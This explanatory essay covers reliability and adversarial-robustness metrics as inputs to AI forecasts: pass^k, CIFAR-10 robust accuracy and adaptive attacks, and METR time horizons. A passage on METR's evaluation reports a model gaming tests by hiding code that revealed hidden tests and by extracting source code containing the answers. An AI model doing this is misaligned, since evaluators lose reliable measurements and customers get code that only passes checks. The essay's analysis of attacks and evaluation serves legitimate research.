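# Reliability and adversarial test scores as inputs to AI forecasts

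## What reliability metrics measure and how forecasts use them

AI forecasters estimate what AI systems will be able to do at a future date, or when a system will first have a particular ability. Most forecasts start from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the results. Developers or outside testers report the share of tasks that each new model gets right, and forecasters plot these shares against the models' release dates and extend the line.

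Reliability is how consistently a system performs as intended across repeated runs, changed conditions and hard cases. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) points out that certification in aviation, nuclear power and car-making depends on it. Regulators in those industries want to know how a system behaves under stress and how bad its worst failures are, and a good average score does not show either. AI researchers measure reliability in two main ways. They run each task many times and count the tasks on which the system succeeds every time, or they have people and programs try to make it fail, which is called adversarial testing. Both kinds of result are evidence about deployment readiness, meaning whether a system fails rarely and mildly enough for a given purpose and degree of supervision.

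### The basic measures

The usual benchmark score is the mean success rate, which is the share of attempts that succeed, averaged over tasks. *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of 480 tasks for AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step work with software tools), defines it as the probability that an agent passes a randomly chosen task in a single run. An agent that handles 90 of 100 refund requests correctly has a mean success rate of 90%.

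Pass^k, pronounced "pass hat k", is the probability that a system succeeds on the same task in all of k runs, averaged over tasks. If an agent handles the same refund request eight times and makes a mistake once, that request counts as a failure for pass^8. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed the measure for customer-service agents in *τ-bench*. Programmers already had pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@k suits coding because automatic tests can pick out a successful attempt, whereas a customer-service agent gets only one attempt at a customer's refund request.

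To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each task n times, counts the c successes, and calculates the fraction of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. That fraction is C(c,k)/C(n,k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Suppose the agent succeeds in 7 of 8 runs on some task. Of the 28 possible pairs of runs, 21 consist of two successes, so the task scores 0.75 in the average across tasks for pass^2, and it scores 0 for pass^8 because one of the 8 runs failed.

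The remaining measures come from adversarial testing. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a system still classifies correctly after an attacker has altered them within a fixed limit. Suppose a program labels 950 of 1,000 photographs correctly, and an attacker can then change each pixel's brightness by an amount too small for the eye to notice. If 600 labels are still correct afterwards, the accuracy is 95% and the robust accuracy is 60%. The 60% is an upper bound because a better attacker might have found alterations that cause more errors.

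Attack success rate is either the share of attacks that make a system do what its developer forbids, or the share of targets for which at least one attack does so. The two rates can differ widely. Suppose a tester takes 200 forbidden requests and tries ten disguised wordings of each on a chatbot. If 40 of the 2,000 attempts work, the attack success rate is 2% by attempt. If those 40 successes are spread over 30 of the requests, the rate is 15% by target.

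Robust accuracy and attack success rate can be interpreted only with a threat model, the stated assumptions about what attackers know, what they may change and what resources they have. The same system will score very differently against an attacker with a copy of the photograph program and a week of computing time than against a member of the public with a chat window and an afternoon. A trend line through scores from different threat models therefore partly reflects changes in the attackers.

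### Why averages mislead

Two agents can have the same mean success rate of 90% but different pass^8 scores. The first succeeds 90% of the time on every task, so its pass^8 is 0.9^8, or 0.43. The second always solves 90% of the tasks and never solves the other 10%, so its pass^8 is 0.90. A benchmark table would show them as equals, but a company would much prefer the second agent because it could find out which tasks fail and give those to a person, whereas the first may fail on any task. Rabanser and colleagues likewise criticize accuracy scores for not distinguishing an agent that fails predictably on particular tasks from one that fails at random equally often.

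These two agents are the extreme cases. For a given mean success rate, pass^k is lowest when every task has the same success rate, which makes it equal to the mean raised to the power k. It is highest when the agent always succeeds or always fails on each task, which makes it equal to the mean. When k is 2, pass^k equals the square of the mean plus the variance of the success rate across tasks. So pass^k adds to the average information about how unevenly successes are spread across tasks.

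The original τ-bench results are a useful example, though the model is long obsolete. Each task was a conversation with a simulated customer, and a program checked whether the shop's database ended in the right state. OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of single runs in the retail tasks. Its pass^8, the chance of succeeding on all eight runs of a task, would have been 2% if every task were equally uncertain, and 61% if it always solved some tasks and never solved the rest. Yao and colleagues measured about 25%, so GPT-4o must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others only some of the time. Flaws in the test can also cause consistent failure, so they ran each retail task more than 40 times with an earlier model and checked by hand every task with a success rate at or near zero.

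Current systems still show the pattern. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which gives agents three attempts at each of a set of analytical decisions, reports that 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero on one class of decisions, and the best agent scored 0.111. On another class, the pass^3 of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, equaled its pass@3, which means that it got each task right either every time or never. An agent can be this consistent and still score poorly. GLM-5.3-Flash was erratic on tasks where it should have stopped and steadier on tasks where it should have gone ahead, while Claude Sonnet 5 showed the reverse. On this evidence, a model's overall reliability is an average across kinds of work, and its reliability may differ widely between them. The samples are small, however, because one class has 18 tasks and a single task therefore moves the result by more than five percentage points.

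The figure also depends on the tester's choice of k and, where scores are graded, on the threshold for a pass. The steady agent above has a pass^3 of 0.73 and a pass^8 of 0.43, so one benchmark's pass^3 is not comparable with another's pass^8. *Claw-Eval* (2026) gives agents graded scores and sets the pass threshold at 0.75. Moving the threshold between 0.70 and 0.80 hardly changed the ranking of models by pass^3, but at 0.90 the rank correlation with the original order fell to 0.74 (1 would be the identical order). A forecast of when a model will reach a given pass^k therefore depends on both choices.

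Pass^k may also stay flat when a new model gains consistency on some tasks and loses it on as many others. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) addresses this by marking each task as consistently solved or not, before and after a change. It then applies the McNemar test, which compares the number of tasks that became consistently solved with the number that stopped being consistently solved.

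These metrics measure how often a system fails. Like the mean success rate, they don't measure how severe the failures are, since a badly formatted answer and a deleted customer database each count as one failure. If two agents each fail once in 100 runs, and a failure costs one owner $5 and the other $100,000, the expected cost per run is five cents for the first owner and $1,000 for the second.

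### Fitting a trend to a score that cannot pass 100%

Forecasters usually transform a benchmark score before fitting a trend, because a straight line through the percentages can exceed 100%. For example, if a score rises from 50% to 90% in a year, a straight line gives 130% for the year after. Forecasters commonly use the logit, ln(p/(1−p)), which is the natural logarithm of the odds of success, where p is the score as a fraction. The logit is 0 at 50% and grows without limit as the score approaches 100%. Fitting a straight line to the logits and converting it back into percentages gives an S-shaped curve that flattens near 100%.

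On the logit scale, the step from 90% to 99% is about 2.4 and the step from 99% to 99.9% is about 2.3. They are nearly equal because each cuts failures by a factor of ten. In percentage points, the first step is ten times the second, which is barely visible on an ordinary chart. The logit is closer to what matters to a user who suffers from the failures.

In the invented example, the odds of success rise from 1:1 to 9:1 in one year, so a straight line in logits multiplies the odds by nine every year. The table follows that line and adds pass^8 for an agent with the same chance of success on every task.

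| Year | Logit | Mean success rate | Pass^8, all tasks equally uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 2.2 | 90% | 43% |
| 2 | 4.4 | 98.8% | 91% |
| 3 | 6.6 | 99.9% | 98.9% |

The mean success rate reaches 90% in year 1, and pass^8 reaches it about a year later. If the agent either always passed or always failed each task, both would reach 90% at the same time. Two forecasters who agree on the mean at every point could therefore disagree by a year about when the system becomes consistent, and they would need repeated runs of the same tasks to find out who was right.

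The straight line is an assumption, and the data for testing it are poorest at success rates near 100%, where the assumption matters most. On a benchmark of 480 tasks, a success rate of 99% means about five failures and a rate of 99.9% means none or one, so luck alone can move a model from one level to the other. A perfect score has an infinite logit and cannot go on the chart. If 2% of the answer key is wrong, a flawless system scores 98%, and the fitted curve flattens because of errors in the benchmark rather than limits in the technology.

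### What no failures can establish

A tester may see no failures at all in a highly reliable system. By the rule of three, if n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1−p)^n, where p is the failure rate. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A tester therefore needs 100 trials without a failure to support a claim of "less than 3%", and 3,000 to support a claim of less than one in a thousand.

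In January 2026, METR, an organisation that measures AI by the length of the tasks it can complete, published a note by one of the method's main authors. He estimates that measuring performance at 99% success would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in every band of task length, which matches the arithmetic above, since 3/300 is 1%. He wants the tasks to be diverse because a narrow set could miss the kind that the system would fail in use.

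Independence is the condition that testers most easily break. If an agent runs 480 tasks eight times each and succeeds in all 3,840 trials, the rule puts its failure rate below 0.08% only if repeated runs of the same task are independent. If failure depends mainly on which task the agent gets, the effective number of trials is closer to 480 and the bound is closer to 0.6%. *APEX-Agents* accounts for this by resampling whole tasks, rather than single runs, when it computes its margins of error.

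The rule gives little assurance against an attacker, who looks for a weak spot and returns to it rather than drawing trials at random. Even an attacker who doesn't search for weak spots gains from repeated tries. A trick that works once in 100 tries has a 95% probability of working at least once in 300 independent tries. Pass@k correctly measures that attacker's chance of success, although it overstates the reliability of a customer-service agent.

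### Three uses in a forecast

People can forecast a reliability metric directly, as they did with robust accuracy in a 2021 forecasting contest. Such a forecast is easy to score if the threat model and the test stay fixed. Official risk ratings are less closely related to reliability, but people forecast them too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey in which forecasters predicted both benchmark results and OpenAI's preparedness scores, the company's ratings of how dangerous its models' abilities are. Their record on the ratings was mixed. Forecasting a rating requires predicting the company's judgement as well as the model.

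Forecasts can also use a metric as a threshold that defines when an event has happened. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), a question on a public forecasting site, asks when a single system will meet four conditions. The system must reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges try to tell the machine from a person, and direct a robot in assembling a model Ferrari. It must also average 90% on MMLU, an exam in dozens of subjects, some at professional level, and solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, with its first answer.

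Only the exam condition is clearly met, since OpenAI reported a score of more than 90% for its o1 model in 2024. Developers now favour newer programming tests over APPS, so the APPS condition remains unconfirmed. Nobody appears to have demonstrated the robot assembly. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes a 2025 Turing test of GPT-4.5 that lasted five minutes.

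The Metaculus AGI question requires less reliability than it seems to. Its March 2026 text, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, includes the word "reliably" but accepts a single demonstration. An older version, copied in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, required at least 75% in every exam subject as well as a minimum mean score, but the 2026 text keeps only the mean requirement.

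The Metaculus community median was April 2030 in February 2025, July 2032 that August, and February 2033 in June 2026. On 26 October 2026 it was back down to November 2030, with quartiles at March 2028 and October 2036. The forecast date is when the last condition is met, so a forecaster may change it because of robots alone.

Finally, reliability metrics can give forecasters a reason to discount a capability forecast. Each use of a system has a readiness threshold, the level of a reliability metric that the use requires. According to the METR note, some tasks where errors are serious and hard to check are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. In the invented example above, the mean reaches 90% in year 1. If the same line holds, it reaches 98% about nine months later, so the discount is about nine months.

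Real discounts may be far larger. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark extrapolations in November 2026 with figures that OpenAI and Google had released on their own staff's use of AI. He estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks that take an expert about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The extrapolations were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Part of that gap comes from how task length was measured, since an expert in a field may work up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled people who timed the benchmark tasks. The OpenAI figure also includes Naam's own upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. But both sets of figures use the same 80% success rate, so a stricter standard of success cannot explain the difference. Naam attributes it to the messiness of real work. Rerunning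 the benchmark's own tasks would not have revealed this effect, because it comes from a change in conditions.

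## Adversarial image recognition: forecasts made in 2021 and the results since

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, organised the 2021 contest in which people forecast robust accuracy. His research group asked forecasters on Hypermind, a website where people compete for prize money, to predict the best score any AI system would have reached on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Three of the benchmarks measured average performance: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (the multiple-choice exam also used in the Metaculus question) and Something Something v2 (recognising actions in short videos). The fourth measured reliability, using robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

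Between 60 and 70 people took part. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000 spread over the four years, or about $20 per person for each year's question. Participants entered a probability distribution for each score, so Steinhardt could check how much probability they gave to the actual result as well as how far off their central estimate was. Some complained that the website limited how wide a distribution they could enter.

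### What the attacker may change

The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, each belonging to one of ten classes such as horse, frog or ship. Three numbers between 0 and 255 represent the colour of each pixel. In the contest's version of the task, the attacker may change each number by at most 8, or about 3% of the full range. Researchers write this limit as 8/255. The attacker also has a complete copy of the model.

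Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, describe the standard way to find a damaging alteration. The attacker's program starts from a random alteration within the limit. For every colour value, it calculates whether an increase or a decrease would raise the model's loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label. It moves each value a small step in the harmful direction, cuts back any change that exceeds 8, and repeats. If x is the photograph, y its correct label, f the model, L the loss and δ the alteration, the program is looking for

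max L(f(x + δ), y), with no element of δ above 8/255 in size.

The main defence is adversarial training. The developer runs this attack on the training photographs and adjusts the model to minimise its average loss on the altered versions. With ten attack steps per photograph, each round of training takes about nine times as much computation as ordinary training.

Researchers usually measure robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. A model gets credit for a photograph only if it labels it correctly under all four. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists each model's AutoAttack score and its best known robust accuracy, which is lower if somebody has found a stronger attack on that model. An ordinary classifier on the leaderboard labels 94.78% of unaltered photographs correctly and 0.0% of attacked ones.

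### The first year's results

The table compares the crowd's central estimates for June 2022 with the results.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

The MATH and MMLU results fell outside the crowd's 90% intervals. The video and robustness results were near the edges of the forecast distributions, but the forecasters had given them a reasonable amount of probability. Robust accuracy was the only score below its forecast. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying because it suggested that capabilities were advancing quickly while safety properties advanced slowly.

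The contrast is partly due to chance. Google's Minerva model raised the MATH record from about 7% to 50.3%, and its developers released that result on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed. If they had waited until 1 July, MATH would have fallen almost six points short of its forecast, a larger shortfall than that for robust accuracy. MMLU would then have been the only benchmark far above its forecast.

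The crowd expected the record for robust accuracy to rise by about 3.8 points in under a year, but it apparently did not rise at all. RobustBench lists a model from March 2021 with a robust accuracy of 66.56%, and no model from the following 15 months has a higher score that survived later attacks. The 66.6% used to settle the question in June 2022 was therefore apparently already the record before the contest opened.

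Steinhardt's review of the second year scored only MATH and MMLU. The MATH record reached 69.6% in June 2023, within the range that the Hypermind crowd had predicted a year earlier. After GPT-4 came out, the MMLU record again went far above the crowd's range. Steinhardt's accounts of the contest give a number for the crowd's 2022 estimate of robust accuracy but not for its 2023 to 2025 estimates, so readers cannot score later results against those. A model presented in July 2023 reached 70.69% robust accuracy, about a year after the crowd expected 70.4%. On MATH, by contrast, the crowd's original estimate for June 2025 was 52%, and Minerva came within two points of it three years early.

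### The record before and after the contest

The next table shows the best robust accuracy on RobustBench among models dated no later than the end of each year. The figures come from the leaderboard as of April 2026 and account for all attacks known by then.

| End of year | Best robust accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 15.5 |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 6.3 |
| 2021 | 66.56% | 0.7 |
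| 2022 | 66.56% | 0 |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 4.5 |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 2.6 |
| 2025 | 73.71% | 0 |

The data available to forecasters in August 2021 showed a gain of about 22 points between 2018 and 2020. Extending that trend in a straight line gives more than 75% by June 2022. The crowd forecast 70.4%, which implied a sharp slowdown but was still too high.

The record rose again when researchers found better training data. Adversarial training needs far more images than CIFAR-10 contains, so developers add synthetic ones. The 2023 record-holders used 50 million synthetic images, in one case made by an improved image generator. Bartoldson and colleagues, who set the 2024 record, used 300 million and split their computing budget more efficiently between model size and the amount of data.

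The top robust accuracy on the leaderboard rose by 7.1 points between mid-2022 and mid-2024. Two more years at that rate would bring it to about 81% in mid-2026. In April 2026 the top score was still 73.71%, so the extrapolation was about seven points too high. Fitting the line to the logit of the score lowers the prediction only to about 80%. The starting date matters more. The record that stood in mid-2022 was set in March 2021, and a line from that date rises only 2.1 points a year and reaches about 78%. Every version predicts a gain, because two data points from a good period can't show that progress comes in bursts.

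The leaderboard lists ten models dated 2024 and none dated 2025 or 2026. This gap suggests that researchers lost interest in the benchmark or that its maintainers stopped updating it, rather than that the problem became too hard. Three of the 2024 models have a robust accuracy below 60%, so researchers evidently submit models that are nowhere near the record of 73.71%. If they had kept trying and failing to beat it, some weaker entries should have appeared after 2024. A forecaster who extrapolates a record is also predicting how many people will keep working on it, and for an old benchmark that may be the harder part of the forecast.

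### When a better attack lowers the score

Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy, so it can fall years later without any change to the model, as it did for the second entry on the leaderboard. An ordinary benchmark score doesn't change once it has been marked correctly.

MeanSparse modifies an image classifier that has already gone through adversarial training, without retraining it. Each layer of the classifier passes on a large set of numbers, grouped into channels. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, calculated the mean and standard deviation of each channel over the training photographs, then inserted a step that replaces any value close to the channel's mean with the mean itself. They reasoned that small variations around the mean carry little information about the picture but give an attacker something to exploit.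 On the 2023 record-holder, the step raised the AutoAttack score from 71.07% to 72.08%, with almost no loss of accuracy on unaltered photographs.

Adding the same step to the 2024 record-holder gave 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have been a new record. Most of AutoAttack depends on gradients, which measure how the loss responds to a slight change in each value. Within the range that MeanSparse flattens, a slight change has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and gives an attacker no guidance. Amini and colleagues had noticed that these zero gradients made it harder to train a model with the step in place. A later adaptive attack, meaning one designed against this particular defence, used a smooth substitute for the flat step to calculate gradients, but kept the real step when testing whether the attack worked.

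Under that attack, the score fell from 75.28% to 73.10%, and the score of the version built on the 2023 model fell from 72.08% to 68.94%. Both were then below the scores of the same models without MeanSparse, so the apparent gains of 1.6 points and one point seem to have appeared only because the earlier attack was too weak.

These corrections, of 2.2 and 3.1 points, are large compared with the record's rise of about 3.6 points a year between 2022 and 2024. Testing with too weak an attack can therefore overstate a result by most of a year's progress.

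A similar error could have reversed the outcome of Steinhardt's contest. A model presented at NeurIPS 2021, a machine-learning conference, added a component to the March 2021 record-holder. It scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, slightly above the crowd's forecast for June 2022. An attacker can bypass the component by altering photographs to fool the original model and then showing them to the modified one. When testers added such photographs to AutoAttack, robust accuracy fell to 64.20%. Anyone judging by AutoAttack scores alone would have concluded that robustness had improved slightly faster than forecast.

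Anyone writing a forecasting question about robust accuracy therefore has to name the attack and state whether later corrections count. If they do, the forecaster also has to predict how hard people will try to break the leading models. The top entry is probably at less risk of correction than MeanSparse, since it relies on adversarial training and has no step that hides the gradients.

### A ceiling near 90%

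Bartoldson and colleagues made a forecast of a different kind. They related robust accuracy to the resources that go into a model, so their prediction depends on the size of the budget and not on the date. Formulas of this type are called scaling laws, and developers of language models use them to plan training runs. For perfect training images, the law is

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of training images. The researchers estimated the other five quantities from experiments. The first term shrinks as the model grows, and the second shrinks as the training set grows. E is the part of the loss that remains however large both become. The loss combines performance on altered and unaltered photographs, and the researchers converted it into accuracy afterwards.

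The law accounts for flaws in synthetic images. FID measures how much a set of generated images differs statistically from real ones, and is zero for a perfect match. Bartoldson and colleagues multiplied E by (1 + FID)^ε and B by (1 + FID)^ζ, and estimated ε and ζ along with the law's other parameters. Poorer images therefore raise the lowest loss that any model can reach and change how much additional images help. The estimated minimum loss was 0.56 with images from one of the best generators available and 0.48 with perfect images.

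To fit the law, Bartoldson and colleagues trained models with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million images. The law implied that the previous record-holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the compute used to train it and had been trained on too few images. They tested this by training a model with 79 million parameters on more images, using the same total compute. As the law predicted, the smaller model did better, scoring 71.59% against 70.69%.

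Their long-range prediction is much less encouraging. Robust accuracy rises slowly with computing power and levels off at about 90%. The record model took a little over 10^21 FLOP to train (a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation). At 10^25 FLOP and with perfect images, the predicted loss is 0.53, only 0.05 above the minimum. Reaching human performance would take about 10^30 FLOP, close to a billion times as much as the record model used. The researchers estimate that this would keep 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time running for 3,000 years. No experiment came near that scale, and all of them used one family of model designs. The figure therefore mainly shows that more computing power alone won't solve the problem, and a better training method could change it entirely.

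The plateau could have been an artefact of the formula, which allows for a permanent minimum. Bartoldson and colleagues looked for a cause in the photographs. Their best model mislabelled 2,629 of the 10,000 test photographs under attack. Three members of the research team labelled these altered photographs, rating their confidence as high or low, and then labelled the originals. GPT-4 also labelled the altered photographs. The team members were about 25% less accurate on the altered photographs than on the originals.

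An altered photograph counted as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. Of the 2,629 photographs, 727 were invalid. Some no longer showed any recognisable object. In 39% of the invalid ones, the attack had produced a picture of something else, and most of the people gave the same wrong label as the model. The benchmark still counts "horse" as the only right answer for a photograph of a horse, even if it no longer looks like one after the attack.

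If the three people had labelled the other 7,371 photographs correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, very close to the plateau in the scaling law. This agreement is suggestive but weakly supported, because all three belonged to the team and were not shown those photographs. If they had mislabelled 2% of them, their average accuracy would be 89%.

Invalid photographs limit the score a model can reach, as a faulty answer key would. Excluding the 727 invalid photographs raises the record model's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimated human average from 90.46% to 96.46%. Testers can't correct the problem once, as they could with an answer key, because AutoAttack alters the photographs anew for each model. A list of invalid photographs made for today's best model therefore wouldn't fit its successor. The share of invalid photographs may also grow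 as models improve, since earlier experiments that Bartoldson and colleagues cite found that alterations fool people more easily when the attacked model is robust.

The ceiling doesn't explain why the record stopped in 2024. A forecaster can build it into the logit curve by replacing the odds p/(1−p) with p/(0.9−p). Fitted to the scores for 2022 and 2024, this curve predicts 79% for mid-2026, only one point less than the curve without a ceiling. By 2034 the predictions are 88% with the ceiling and 94% without it. The invalid photographs therefore matter little when forecasting a few years ahead from 74%, but they may make it impossible for robust accuracy to pass 95% on this test.

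### Whether safety lags behind capability

Steinhardt drew his conclusion from one robustness benchmark over one year, and the result was within the range that forecasters considered plausible. The website also limited how wide their distributions could be, and some participants would have given extreme results more probability if they could, which makes the miss even less surprising. The result was a shortfall only relative to what the crowd expected. If the crowd had predicted 65%, the same unchanged record would have exceeded the forecast.

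Later evidence supports Steinhardt's conclusion about capabilities better than his conclusion about safety. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers a separate 2022 tournament in which participants again underestimated language models on MATH and MMLU. Specialists had given the MATH result a probability of 21.4% and the MMLU result 25%. Superforecasters, who have outstanding records on general forecasting questions, had given them 9.3% and 7.2%. The surprise in Steinhardt's contest was therefore not limited to a poorly paid crowd on one website. For robust accuracy, the public comparison of forecast and result stops at June 2022.

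Progress on robust accuracy was slow, with no gain in 2022 or 2025. But its gains are hard to compare with those on MATH, because MATH scores started near zero, while robust accuracy started at two thirds and has a ceiling near 90%. One rough adjustment is to compare how much of the remaining distance each score covered. Robust accuracy covered about 30% of the distance to 90% in the two years to mid-2024, while MATH covered 39% of the distance to 100% in the single year to June 2023. Progress on robustness still looks slower, but by much less than the raw point gains suggest. Companies were also investing far more in language models than in robust classifiers for tiny photographs, which remained a research topic. The data can't show how much of the slower progress was due to the difficulty of the problem and how much to the lack of funding.

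Slow progress in robustness did not predict slow progress in general. The robustness record did not improve for 15 months, during which the MATH record rose from about 7% to 50%. Even within image recognition, accuracy on unaltered photographs and accuracy under attack are only weakly related. The ordinary classifier on RobustBench scores 94.78% on unaltered photographs and the robustness record-holder scores 93.68%, but their scores under attack differ by almost 74 points. Using robust accuracy in 2022 to lower a forecast of average performance would have made that forecast worse.

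It is less clear whether general capability makes a model more robust. GPT-4, which had no special training for the task, labelled 44% of the 2,629 altered photographs correctly, while the three people averaged about 64%. The study doesn't report GPT-4's accuracy on the originals, so it may have struggled with the small size of the pictures rather than the alterations. The alterations also weren't designed to fool GPT-4, and an attacker with a copy of it could probably have lowered its score much further.

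Robust accuracy matters for deployment when somebody has a reason to fool the system and the means to do so. A program that checks identity documents without supervision needs it, unlike one that sorts holiday photographs. However, a forger is unlikely to work under the conditions of the CIFAR-10 tests, and may have no copy of the model but be free to change colour values by far more than the 3% those tests allow. To estimate when the identity checker will be ready, a forecaster would need a measure of robust accuracy under the forger's conditions. Bartoldson and colleagues see the CIFAR-10 record as a broader warning that if developers cannot secure a classifier for ten kinds of tiny photographs, they may find it impractical to secure large general-purpose models. Adaptive attacks on language-model defences provide more direct evidence about those models.

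## Task length at 50%, 80% and 99% success

AI agents also fail when nobody is attacking them, and they fail more often on longer tasks. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which METR predicts that a model will succeed at a stated rate. The same test runs give 50%, 80% and, in principle, 99% horizons, so a forecaster can ask how much later an ability will arrive if it has to be dependable. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure and found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

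### From human times to a horizon

METR first measures how long its tasks take people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

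Next, the model attempts every task six times. A program called a scaffold gives it tools and passes it the result of each action. Each run has limits on time and on how much text the model may process. Software and human reviewers then check the runs for cheating. METR's original version used about eight runs per task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.

METR then fits a logistic curve to the results. This is the S-shaped curve from the first section, with the logarithm of task length in place of the date. One way to write it is

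p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/T50)^b),

where p(t) is the predicted success rate on tasks that take a person t minutes, T50 is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

The last step is to find the task length at which the curve crosses the chosen success rate. For 80%, that length is T50 × (1/4)^(1/b). Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, so its b is about 1. A smaller b means a flatter curve and a wider gap between the two horizons.

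The 80% horizon is not a separate measurement, because the curve has only two adjustable numbers. METR warned in its January note that better results on very hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon, since the extra successes flatten the whole curve.

An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours may succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is measured by how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The horizon applies mainly to software work. According to the January note, horizons are 40 to 100 times lower for tasks in which the agent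 has to operate a computer by looking at the screen.

### The latest horizons

METR published its most recent update on 20 November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that take people far longer than the earlier ones, and some that are more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand and presumably refer to 50% success, METR's usual standard.

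The original trend, extended in a straight line, put a horizon of one working month (167 hours) in 2030. If the horizon is 40 hours in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach 167 hours in the summer of 2027, which would mean the original trend was much too slow.

Naam puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, at about four hours. His comparison with OpenAI's staff data implies about nine hours for the best models in November. That figure comes from a rule of thumb rather than direct measurement. The rule is that five extra points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. METR reports that the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends.

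The measurement is weakest at the upper end of the scale. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it also added a notice that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. According to METR's January description of that task suite, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, and the other 26 had estimates. The 95% intervals are correspondingly wide, running from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

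Estimates of the growth rate are more robust than estimates of the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting the people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two testers would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test for one possible bias in the doubling time, which would arise if METR had given harder tasks to stronger people.

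Cheating is another source of uncertainty in the measured horizon. In METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, the detected cheating rate was higher than for any public model METR had tested with the same type of scaffold. On one task, the agent hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. On another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such runs. There is good reason to count them as failures when using the horizon to judge deployment readiness, because a customer who asks for a working program gets little from one that only passes the tests.

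### Ord's half-life model

METR doesn't report time horizons above 80% success. To estimate the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time, a forecaster needs a theory of how agents fail. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest one, a constant hazard rate. In his model, an agent that hasn't yet failed has the same chance of failing in the next minute, however far into the task it is. These minutes measure how long a person would need for the work, so the agent's own speed doesn't affect its predicted success rate.

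Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, and Ord treats the 50% horizon as the agent's half-life. The chance of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/T50).

An agent with a half-life of one working day has a 50% chance of completing a one-day task and a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. In general, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

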